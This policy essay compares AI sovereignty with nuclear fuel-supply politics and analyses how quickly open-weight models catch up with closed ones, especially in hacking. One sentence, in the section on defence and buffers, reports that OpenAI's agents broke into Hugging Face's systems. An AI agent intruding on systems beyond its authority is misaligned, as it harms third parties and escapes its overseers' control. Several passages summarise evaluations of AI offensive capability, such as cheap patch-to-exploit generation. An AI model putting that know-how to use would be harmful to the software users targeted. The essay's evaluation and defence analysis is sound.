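A regulator that relies on a foreign institute's AI tests and a utility that relies on foreign reactor fuel both need their suppliers to keep their promises for years. Some governments accept the risk of a broken promise in return for a cheaper or better service. Others want to own the sensitive technology, and in the nuclear case they argue that a treaty entitles them to it.

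### What Article IV protects

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The right applies without discrimination, but parties must exercise it in conformity with Articles I and II, which forbid them to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. The article's second paragraph commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Neither paragraph mentions enrichment or reprocessing.

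On the broad reading, the right to produce nuclear energy includes making the fuel, so a party may enrich uranium as long as its purpose is peaceful and it accepts nuclear safeguards. On the narrow reading, the right covers only activities that fit the treaty's aim of preventing the spread of weapons, and a plant that could quickly switch to making bomb material may fail that test even under inspection. American officials have usually taken some version of the narrow view. During talks with Iran in 2013, Secretary of State John Kerry said that the treaty contains no right to enrich.

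The broad reading fits the text and the treaty's history better. William Foster, who led the American negotiators, told the Senate in 1968 that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not break the treaty if the plant was under nuclear safeguards. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil, which have no nuclear weapons, have all enriched uranium while party to the treaty, with little objection. But a right to build an enrichment plant does not settle whether suppliers must sell one, and the word "possible" leaves them some discretion. A government can therefore accept that Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium and still refuse to sell it centrifuges.

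In 2010 the treaty's review conference agreed that parties should respect each other's fuel-cycle choices. No review conference since has agreed on an outcome, and the dispute remains unresolved.

### Fuel guarantees with a condition attached

In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers guarantee reasonably priced reactor fuel to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. He also wanted suppliers to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country that did not already have a full-scale working plant. Two years later the United States and five other supplier countries suggested a backup fuel supply for customers that had chosen not to build such plants.

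Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, objected. They argued that countries already enriching uranium would keep their plants, while all others would give up a permanent option to enrich in exchange for a promise of fuel.

India's experience suggested that such a promise might not hold. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for the Tarapur power station for 30 years. After India's nuclear test, Congress passed the 1978 law that required safeguards on all of a customer's facilities. India refused them, American deliveries stopped, and France took over the supply in the early 1980s. The United States had good reason to change its policy, but a new domestic law had still overridden the agreement.

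The IAEA's Board eventually approved two fuel reserves that customers could use without renouncing anything. In 2009 it approved a Russian reserve by 23 votes to 8, with only developing countries voting against. In 2010 it approved the agency's own reserve, now in Kazakhstan, by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. A country that buys from the Kazakh reserve must accept nuclear safeguards on all its nuclear material, but it keeps whatever right it has to enrich. The reserve can hold 90 tonnes, about enough to fill one large reactor, and nobody bought from it in its first five years. It may reassure small customers, but it cannot show whether countries would give up enrichment in return for secure fuel, because buyers do not have to do so.

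### Iran's claim

Iran has an unusually concrete reason to distrust foreign suppliers. In the 1970s the Shah's government bought an indirect 10% share in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and lent $1 billion towards its plant. The two sides fell out over the contracts after the 1979 revolution, and Iran never received any enriched uranium.

Iran's conduct weakened its case for a right to enrich uranium. It built its enrichment plant at Natanz in secret until an opposition group exposed it in 2002, and the IAEA's Board found in 2005 that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations. The UN Security Council then ordered it to suspend enrichment. Even a government that accepts the broad reading of Article IV can therefore argue that Iran had forfeited the right for a time. The 2015 nuclear deal lifted the Council's orders and let Iran enrich within limits. The orders returned in September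 2025 after Britain, France and Germany triggered their reinstatement, a step that Iran, Russia and China regard as invalid.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, partly to destroy its nuclear programme, but the war does not seem to have changed Iran's position on enrichment. In June, when a draft accord was close, Iran's official news agency said any final agreement should include the right to enrich and to keep the enriched material, according to AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*. Shorouk News' *إيران* reports that in November the foreign ministry's spokesman said the treaty guarantees this right and Iran would honour the treaty for as long as it remained a party. Russia's envoy to the IAEA also defends Iran's "inalienable right", according to *Russia dismisses US call for Iran to abandon ‘inalienable right’* (2026) from Press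 TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

The talks had made little progress by the end of November. Infobae's *Irán asegura que su propuesta "razonable y equilibrada" para reabrir el estrecho* (2026) describes an April ceasefire and a June memorandum, followed within days by renewed American bombing over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. A senior Iranian official told Reuters that Iran sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar in November but would discuss it only after Washington met seven demands (The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*).

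A secure fuel supply alone would probably not settle the dispute over Iran's enrichment. Russia already supplies fuel for Iran's only power reactor, and Iran now treats enrichment as a matter of sovereignty as well as supply.

### Saudi Arabia bargains, the Emirates renounce

Saudi Arabia insisted on keeping its full enrichment rights as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*. The 30-year agreement that Saudi Arabia and the United States signed in July 2026 postpones a decision on enrichment through a two-year joint study of whether it makes sense in the kingdom. These terms differ sharply from those the Emirates accepted.

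| | Emirates, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Renounced | Possible after the study, at first below 5% and perhaps later up to 20% |
| Reprocessing | Renounced | No comparable renunciation |
| Inspection | Additional Protocol, with wider IAEA access | Bilateral arrangement, apparently limited to sites of US-Saudi cooperation |

The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) gives the enrichment levels, and the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) describes the limits on inspection. Both organisations oppose the deal. Trump has said the deal does not allow enrichment, but The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns* explains that the deal leaves room for the US to approve enrichment later. The same article reports that Grossi,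 the IAEA's director general, considers the inspection terms satisfactory.

If the study favours enrichment, a US consortium is expected to own, guard and run the centrifuges on Saudi soil, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *US greenlights Saudi nuclear deal*. This would be a version of the "black box" plant. Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* doubts that Washington could stop knowledge from leaking or protect the plant in a war. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia may still pursue it after ten years, alone or with another country.

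Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the terms by pointing to competition from China and Russia. "We're not the only show in town," he said, according to The Pulse of NH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*. Critics worry more about the kingdom's motives. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would get nuclear weapons if Iran did, and the Cato Institute cites a September 2026 American intelligence assessment that Riyadh has not ruled them out. Guaranteed fuel will not persuade a government to give up a weapons option it wants to keep.

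In early December the Senate was preparing to vote on blocking the nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia. Both chambers would have to reject it, and Trump could veto their decision. If the agreement isn't blocked, the review period ends in mid-December, but the two governments must still exchange letters before it takes effect, according to Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). Trump has suggested that he won't do so until Saudi Arabia normalises relations with Israel.

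The Emirates had little economic reason to enrich. Holdren's figure for a large reactor is 146,000 SWU a year, so their four reactors need about 584,000. At $200 per SWU, roughly the market price in 2025, that costs $117 million a year. The reactors generate about 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so enrichment adds only about 0.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour. The Emirates also avoided depending on a single supplier. In 2012 their nuclear company signed contracts worth about $3 billion with six suppliers, including Russian, French and British firms, for 15 years of fuel materials and services.

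The Saudi terms may still put that choice in doubt. Senator Ed Markey, who opposes the deal, told reporters that the Emirates, Egypt and Turkey "will accept nothing less". The Emirates' agreement already lets them ask for terms as good as their neighbours get.

### What "sovereign AI" can mean

The Emirates gave up enrichment, but they have spent heavily on their own AI. Like many governments, they call this goal sovereignty. The term covers several arrangements that leave foreign suppliers with very different powers.

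| What the state has | Example | What foreign suppliers can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres on its soil | The Abu Dhabi campus that the Emirati company G42 is building with American partners | New chips, and any hosted foreign model |
| A model trained at home | Apertus, which Swiss public institutions released in 2025 | Chips for training its successor |
| Open weights running at home | A hospital server with a downloaded model | Replacement chips and newer models |
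| A contractual guarantee | Microsoft's 2025 promises to European governments | The whole service, if the supplier's government overrides the contract |

A data centre gives a country control over a building and the data in it, but a foreign company may control the models that run there. A national model gives the country more control but is less capable. The largest version of Apertus, a Swiss model, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's rules for frontier models. Its developers published the training data and methods, so Swiss agencies can check what went into it, which they cannot do with GPT-6 Astra. The developers still relied on a foreign company, Nvidia, for the chips they used to train it.

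Downloaded weights are the quickest route to independence, although the user still depends on some developer to keep publishing better ones. A contractual guarantee requires no hardware. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if it lost. This commitment is unusually strong, but nobody knows whether the US government would let Microsoft honour it.

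These differences matter to a supplier responding to a request for "sovereignty". A ministry's request to keep patient records in the country is much easier to meet than a request to train a frontier model.

### After the June 2026 cut-off

When the United States barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, most users lost access for 18 days. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, writes that European officials were publicly frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. He adds that only American institutions were approved in the first stage of the models' return, although the technology affects people everywhere.

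At the United Nations in September, developing countries raised the question of who makes decisions about AI. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), a Reuters report, says that 128 delegations raised AI in the General Assembly's debate, up from five delegations four years earlier. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, saw benefits for public services but warned that poor governance could leave countries "dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere".

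These speakers focused on rules and fairness, and the report quotes none of them asking for a frontier model's weights. Suppliers therefore have considerable room to respond. The Trump administration showed little interest in responding, and the president told the same gathering that fears about AI were vastly overblown.

It is too early to see the cut-off's effect in what states have built. Large data centres take a year or more to plan and build, so most projects under way in late 2026 began earlier. G42 and its partners announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, and India chose the start-ups for its national models before the cut-off. Buying more hardware also does not remove the American veto, because the licence rules of November 2026 cover AI chips going to the Emirates, Brazil and Indonesia.

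### When dependence is a good bargain

For most uses, renting a foreign model costs less than building one and gives better results. It can also be safer, because the provider maintains the model's safeguards and fixes flaws for every customer at once. A government that waits for its own model would also put off part of the economic gain from AI. The Straits Times cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade in good conditions.

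More than one episode supports the case against dependence. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. Washington was at odds with all six, though China also blocks foreign chatbots itself. Friendly countries can lose services too. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the European Union, though not India, had sanctioned it. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

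How much should a state pay to insure against this? Suppose the chance of a cut-off in a given year is p, the cut-off lasts D days, and each day costs the country an amount L. The expected loss each year is

p × D × L.

Suppose, for illustration, that a cut-off happens once in five years and costs $1 million a day. If it lasts 18 days, as in June 2026, the expected loss is 0.2 × 18 × $1 million, or $3.6 million a year. That would justify keeping an open model ready on a local server, but not spending $78 million, the estimated cost of the compute to train GPT-4, especially on a model the country would soon have to replace. If the cut-off lasts a year, the expected loss rises to $73 million a year, and a national model starts to look reasonable.

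The calculation assumes that a cut-off is accidental. But a supplier that wants a concession can cut off access when L is highest and promise to restore it once the customer gives in. Threatening to do so may be enough. Dennis and colleagues compare this power to the leverage some countries already have through oil or financial infrastructure. They also warn that a supplier that breaks its promises can leave a country worse off than if it had never offered help, because the country will have planned around that help.

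Nuclear suppliers have used their leverage over recipients for good ends, as the United States did with Taiwan in the 1970s. A recipient therefore has reason to fear the same leverage that makes the arrangement attractive to a cautious supplier.

Losing access to hosted AI is also more abrupt than losing a supply of nuclear fuel. A power reactor refuels every year or two, and its operator can store several years of fuel in a small space, so a country whose supplier stops delivering has time to find another. A supplier can cut off a hosted model within an hour, and nobody can store answers to questions that users have not yet asked. The only stockpile that would keep the service running is a copy of the weights. Unlike a stock of low-enriched fuel, which does not enable its owner to enrich uranium, that copy contains the capability the supplier wanted to withhold.

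### What each remedy would give away

A health ministry can design its software to work with two companies' models and switch when one fails. This transfers no dangerous capability. But a single US government order could cover every American company, so protection against that requires a supplier elsewhere, often in China, or an open model. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that countries choosing between American and Chinese suppliers are also choosing allies. Wiaterek and Snoeij think India might have enough market power to set its own terms, since it was OpenAI's second-largest market. It could demand both access to frontier systems and the means to build them locally, though a cautious supplier would be most reluctant to share the means.

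Competition among suppliers also weakens the conditions they can attach, as Rubio's defence of the Saudi deal shows. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington policy group, fears that Russia and China may respond to the deal by dropping their restraint and offering partners enrichment and reprocessing. AI companies could similarly compete by offering models with weaker safeguards.

A modest supply guarantee could promise several months' notice before a provider closes a public service, and keep at least one older model available throughout a dispute. Anthropic's older models kept running in June 2026, so a formal promise to keep them available would not have released anything Washington was trying to withhold. The provider should still be able to block a newly discovered dangerous use at once, which it can do without closing the hospital's account. The main weakness, as Tarapur shows, is that the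 supplier country's law can override the contract, so a guarantee would be worth far more if it bound the supplier's government as well as the company.

The terms should also leave out conditions that protect only the supplier's business. Dennis and colleagues give the examples of a ban on developing competing models and a requirement to use the donor's cloud. Some climate technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol came with patent and licensing terms that made it harder for recipients to adapt what they received.

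The strongest guarantee would put the model's weights in escrow with a third party, which would hand them to the recipient if the supplier withdrew. The recipient would then have the whole model just after the two governments had fallen out, when the supplier would have the most reason to worry about how the recipient might use it.

Hosting a model in the recipient's region keeps data there, but an American company that runs the servers must still obey American law. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. The supplier's risk is that the host government could gain physical access to the machines, as it could with American centrifuges in Saudi Arabia. It could expel the operator's staff, keep the machines and try to copy the weights. Until secure hardware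 can run the largest models, suppliers should place abroad only models whose weights they could accept losing.

A shared regional host might reassure neighbours that no single government controls the service. In 2025 negotiators discussed a regional enrichment consortium to settle the dispute with Iran, and Iran insisted that the enrichment take place on its own soil. States could easily have the same argument about where to put a data centre.

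**Giving recipients a voice in the rules** would not require suppliers to give away any model, chip or training method. Accascina suggests that AI developers extend their voluntary testing agreements with Britain and the United States to a small UN unit, so that the other 191 states get some of the same assurance. Consultation would limit a supplier's government and might delay its response in an emergency. But the government could still act first and then give affected countries an explanation within days, which they did not get in June 2026.

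The nuclear fuel reserves suggest that giving recipients a say can change what they will accept. Suppliers proposed the schemes of 2004 and 2006, whereas the agency's own reserve went through a Board on which developing countries had seats. That reserve did not restrict enrichment rights, and no Board member voted against it.

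## How long a withheld capability stays withheld

The value of withholding a capability depends on how long other developers take to build it themselves, usually at lower cost, and on what people do with that time.

### Why followers catch up while leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. A developer spends i dollars on computing power to train a model that reaches performance p:

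p = f_a(f_h(i)).

The function f_h gives the number of operations that the money buys, and f_a gives the performance that those operations produce. Both functions improve over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. A given level of performance then costs less, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

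Suppose a dangerous capability appears once a model is good enough. The company with the largest budget reaches that level first. As improvements make such a model cheaper to build, a company with a moderate budget can afford one, and eventually an individual can. By then the first company has used the same improvements to build a much more capable one.

Leaders can lose this advantage where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves accuracy very little. But leaders can widen the gap by spending more each year and keeping their methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

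### How fast the compute requirement falls

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year, an R-fold fall takes

t = ln R / ln g years.

If training costs fell a hundredfold, a run like GPT-4's, estimated at $78 million, would cost $780,000. If costs fall by a factor of g each year, that takes about 4.2 years when g is 3, 2.6 years when g is 6, and 1.7 years when g is 16.

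Published estimates of g extend beyond this range. Pilz and colleagues collected several for image recognition. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models and found that the compute needed had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. In December 2025, Aaron Scher found a much faster rate by identifying the model that reached each score on general capability indexes with the least compute. He estimated g at 16 or 60, depending on the index, but warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

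| What fell | Period | Factor per year | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations to match AlexNet, an early image classifier | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 8.5 years |
| Operations to classify images with 93% accuracy | 2012–2022 | 2.5 | 5 years |
| Price of classifying images with 93% accuracy | 2017–2021 | 3.8 | 3.5 years |
| Operations to predict text equally well | 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 4.4 years |
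| Operations to match a general capability score | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 1.1 to 1.7 years |

Part of the difference comes from measuring in dollars rather than operations. The performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, which multiplies the yearly factor by 1.4. Ho and colleagues also measured only how well models predict text, whereas post-training can greatly raise a model's test scores with little extra compute. Distillation may account for part of some cheap models' scores.

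The gain from better algorithms also depends on the size of the model. Ho's work implied that training became roughly 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models, or about 1.5 times a year. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, which saves more compute as models get larger. Someone training small models on a small budget has therefore gained much less than the headline figures suggest.

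Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls can vary greatly with the models compared. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3 came 21 months after the original GPT-4 and beat it with about a sixth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. Kimi K2.5 came less than seven months after Grok 4 and slightly beat it with about 1/86 of the compute. However, Epoch calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may simply have used far more compute than it needed. Estimates near a factor of 3 a year are better supported, but they describe one part of training. Scher's figures are closer to what a follower wants to know but much less reliable.

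If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, then in a little over four years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one of 10²⁶ FLOP today. Any legal threshold set in FLOP would therefore gradually stop covering the capabilities it was meant to cover.

### Most followers can simply download

All these estimates are for developers who train their own models. Everyone else can wait for a company to publish the weights of a good enough model, which has recently taken months.

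Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the open model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, then found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Kimi K2.6, for example, was released in April 2026 and scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi's score has an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159, so Epoch could not say with confidence that Gemini was better.

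This method favours the open models. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 separate tasks, such as finding or exploiting a flaw, and ten attempts at the simulated corporate network that Claude Mythos Preview had captured. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the separate tasks as the best closed models of February. On the long network attack, it got only as far as a model from November 2025. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from few scenarios. The institute also did little to get the best out of the open models, so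 it may have underestimated them.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government body CAISI, covers the same model. It also places the model's hacking ability on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and places its overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

Later measurements don't show the gap closing steadily. Barry's October analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), who used an index designed for comparisons over time to find when a public closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's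 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Source | Ability | Period or open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

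The last row shows how much the lag depends on the measurement date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag then grew by one day each day because no better open model appeared. Comparisons on release day therefore understate the usual gap.

Developers may also tune open models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the WeirdML benchmark team, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results fit this. GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Mythos Preview 90% on a public software test, but on a test CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. The WeirdML team adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may serve them badly.

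None of these comparisons includes models that a developer has finished but not released, so the interval is longer when measured from the day a capability first exists.

### The lag differs from one ability to another

Some withheld capabilities can spread sooner than others. Within about four months, Kimi K3, whose developer planned to publish the weights in late July 2026, could occasionally complete a long network attack but could not reliably write exploits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview in the spring. Kimi K3 could not turn any of 41 browser flaws into an exploit that ran the attacker's own code, the most serious kind, while the best closed models did so for about 20.

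The cost of running a model is falling as well. AISI estimated that one full attempt at the network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude Opus 4.5.

In November the testing company Vals compared a DeepSeek model with an OpenAI model that only approved defenders can use. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a report in *WIRED*, says that OpenAI's model achieved 81% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins and DeepSeek's achieved 73%. The difference was larger in the harder scenario, where OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21. Two scenarios are a small sample, but they suggest that OpenAI's restrictions by then withheld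 only a modest advantage at this kind of work.

### A steady lag protects a lead and nothing else

If open models are always L behind closed ones, a capability that first appears in a closed model at time T is available to everyone at T + L. Withholding it therefore delays its spread only by L, even though the leader can stay ahead indefinitely by gaining new capabilities.

In February 2026, only closed models could hack as well as Claude Opus 4.6. Four months later, in June, anyone could download a model that did about as well. American companies still had the lead, because the more capable Mythos Preview had come out in April.

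Export controls on chips can succeed at one aim and fail at another. A government that wants its companies to stay six months ahead can regard a stable gap as success. If it wants no criminal group to be able to write exploits, the same gap only delays failure by six months. Doubling the gap to a year would delay the spread of each capability by another six months, which may be worthwhile, but would not prevent it.

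A lead is useful where attackers and defenders compete directly. A defender with a better model may find a software flaw before an attacker does, and Pilz and colleagues add that a large company can also run many more copies of its model. They doubt that a lead offers the same protection in biology, where even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed by a somewhat weaker one.

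How long L lasts depends partly on a few companies' decisions. If Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon stopped publishing their best weights, most people would have to wait until they could afford to train such a model themselves, which could take years. Once weights are published, hardware also becomes less of an obstacle. An August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year.

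### Using the interval to prepare

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She proposes that governments plan around this buffer, which gives society warning and time to prepare, instead of trying to make it permanent. She argues that as a capability gets cheaper, keeping it from everyone would require increasingly intrusive control over ordinary computing.

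*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) divides preparation for harmful uses of AI into measures that avoid the use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. For AI-assisted ransomware, police could pursue the gangs, and a hospital could patch its software and keep backups so that it can recover from an attack. These measures work whichever model the attacker uses, so they remain useful after the weights have spread.

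Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was a large attempt to use such a buffer. Mediafax reproduces a summary of a study of 13 big American firms that got early access. The 13 disclosed about 120% more software flaws than 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not take part. That is about 36 more per firm each month. The gain was only about 40% when the 13 were compared with 26 large firms from outside China. The 40% figure is fairer because Anthropic chose the participants, and probably chose firms that were good at finding flaws. The study counted disclosed flaws, which is weak evidence of how many customers installed the repairs.

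The gain also went to those Anthropic admitted. The buffer helps a hospital in Niamey only if someone fixes the software it uses and the hospital installs the fix.

### When defence takes longer than the buffer

The main objection to relying on buffers is that they may be too short. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, replies in the same article that open models also help defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Both are probably right, because Hugging Face has many employees who can put a new model to work in a day, while most hospitals have none.

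Fixing software flaws can temporarily help attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before users receive the update. An October 2026 report by Epoch AI describes using GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits would have needed only one click from the victim. Unless updates reach users faster, fixing more flaws during the buffer also gives attackers more material to work from.

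Open-model researcher Nathan Lambert has tried to judge how much harm followed once the buffer ran out. In the autumn he argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview alarming, that little had visibly changed, and that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less "fine". A wave of critical software flaws then emerged, which people began to call "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack and the disruption had mostly hit companies running large digital products. He also cited reports that incident responders were under strain, which he took as a sign that the system was working.

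His evidence reassures me about sudden collapse, but less about the months ahead. Defenders had about half a year between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, and they were still overwhelmed in October. Nobody knows how the autumn would have gone without the early access.

In biology the mismatch is larger. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was a record. That is longer than every lag in the table above, and manufacture and delivery took longer still. A six-month buffer might be enough to tighten screening of DNA orders or buy protective equipment. For a capability that favours the attacker this heavily, governments would have to start preparing before any model has it, or persuade developers not to publish the weights.

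### The centrifuge's slower clock

Nuclear suppliers had much longer before a capability they withheld spread. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, helped develop a simple and effective centrifuge while he was a prisoner in the Soviet Union. After his release in 1956, he rebuilt it at the University of Virginia, where his reports were open to anyone. The basic design was already public when the United States persuaded its allies to make such work secret in 1960.

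In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, who also led the *Science* article on reactor fuel, examined centrifuge programmes in twenty countries. He found that most had built, without foreign help, a machine adequate for making weapons material, often with small teams and ordinary machine tools. Kemp concluded that policymakers could no longer rely on export controls to stop a determined state, even a developing one, and should concentrate on why states want weapons. Iraq's failures in the 1980s show that success was not automatic, and stolen designs clearly saved Pakistan time. But if Kemp is right, the technical barrier had become quite low for many countries decades ago.

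The access effect was enough to cause this, because a bomb takes a fixed amount of enrichment work. The 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium for one bomb take about 4,800 SWU, at 193 SWU per kilogram. About 100 modern Western centrifuges, each doing about 50 SWU a year, could do that in a year. A state whose centrifuges do only 1 SWU a year each would need about 4,800. Urenco's better centrifuges keep it ahead in the fuel market, but they don't stop a country with worse ones from making a bomb.

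Even so, few countries built nuclear weapons. Five had tested them by the end of 1964, and nine have them in 2026. The most recent, North Korea, first tested one in 2006. South Africa built a few and dismantled them. By Miller's count, 21 countries built enrichment or reprocessing plants but no weapons.

Most governments that could have built a bomb decided against it, partly because of the outside pressure Miller describes. A weapons programme also takes years, so other countries had time to threaten or bargain. These restraints held for half a century while nuclear knowledge spread.

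Some of the methods of nuclear diplomacy might also restrain states that consider using AI for a major attack, but they are much less effective against criminals. Nuclear diplomacy had to influence fewer than 200 governments, all of them known and with something to lose. Anyone can download an open model, and although very few people will want to misuse it, a handful may be enough to do serious harm. If an attack takes only an evening to prepare, there is also no time to negotiate.

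Nuclear technology spread more slowly, which also gave governments time to build institutions. Fifteen years passed between Eisenhower's proposal for an atomic agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and ten more before the Nuclear Suppliers Group published its guidelines. An AI capability that reaches open models within half a year will have spread long before governments could negotiate anything similar. They would need to agree in advance on how to respond when a new dangerous capability appears, including who gets early access to defend themselves.

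## What an international AI agency could share

Governments could hand much of this preparation to an international agency. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA that would spread AI's benefits and limit its dangers. Their plans differ most in what the agency would share, and some offer the poorest countries very little.

### What the proposals would hand over

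*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy access to advanced models, or pay developers to build suitable ones, and pass them on to countries that the market serves badly. Commercial models may lack these countries' languages or cost too much, and developers often limit access to protect their secrets. The Collaborative would pool money from member states and aid programmes to buy access, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies. Several of the writers worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, two of the Collaborative's likely suppliers.

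More speculatively, Ho and colleagues also suggest that the Collaborative could offer its models as a reward to states that regulate AI strictly or limit its military use. It could also run powerful models itself to repair the software of critical infrastructure, and give experts a head start in studying new threats.

Ho and colleagues have serious doubts about both uses. Access is only a small part of what poor countries lack, and the necessary education and infrastructure would be expensive, so ordinary aid programmes might do more good. A model strong enough to protect a power grid would also be very useful for attacking one, and the Collaborative might not be able to distribute it widely without losing control of it. Ho and colleagues suggest excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admitting only those that join a governance regime.

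The second doubt applies mainly to frontier models. A Collaborative that only wanted to help clinics and farmers could use older or narrower systems, which are much safer to share. But it would then have less to offer governments in return for accepting strict rules.

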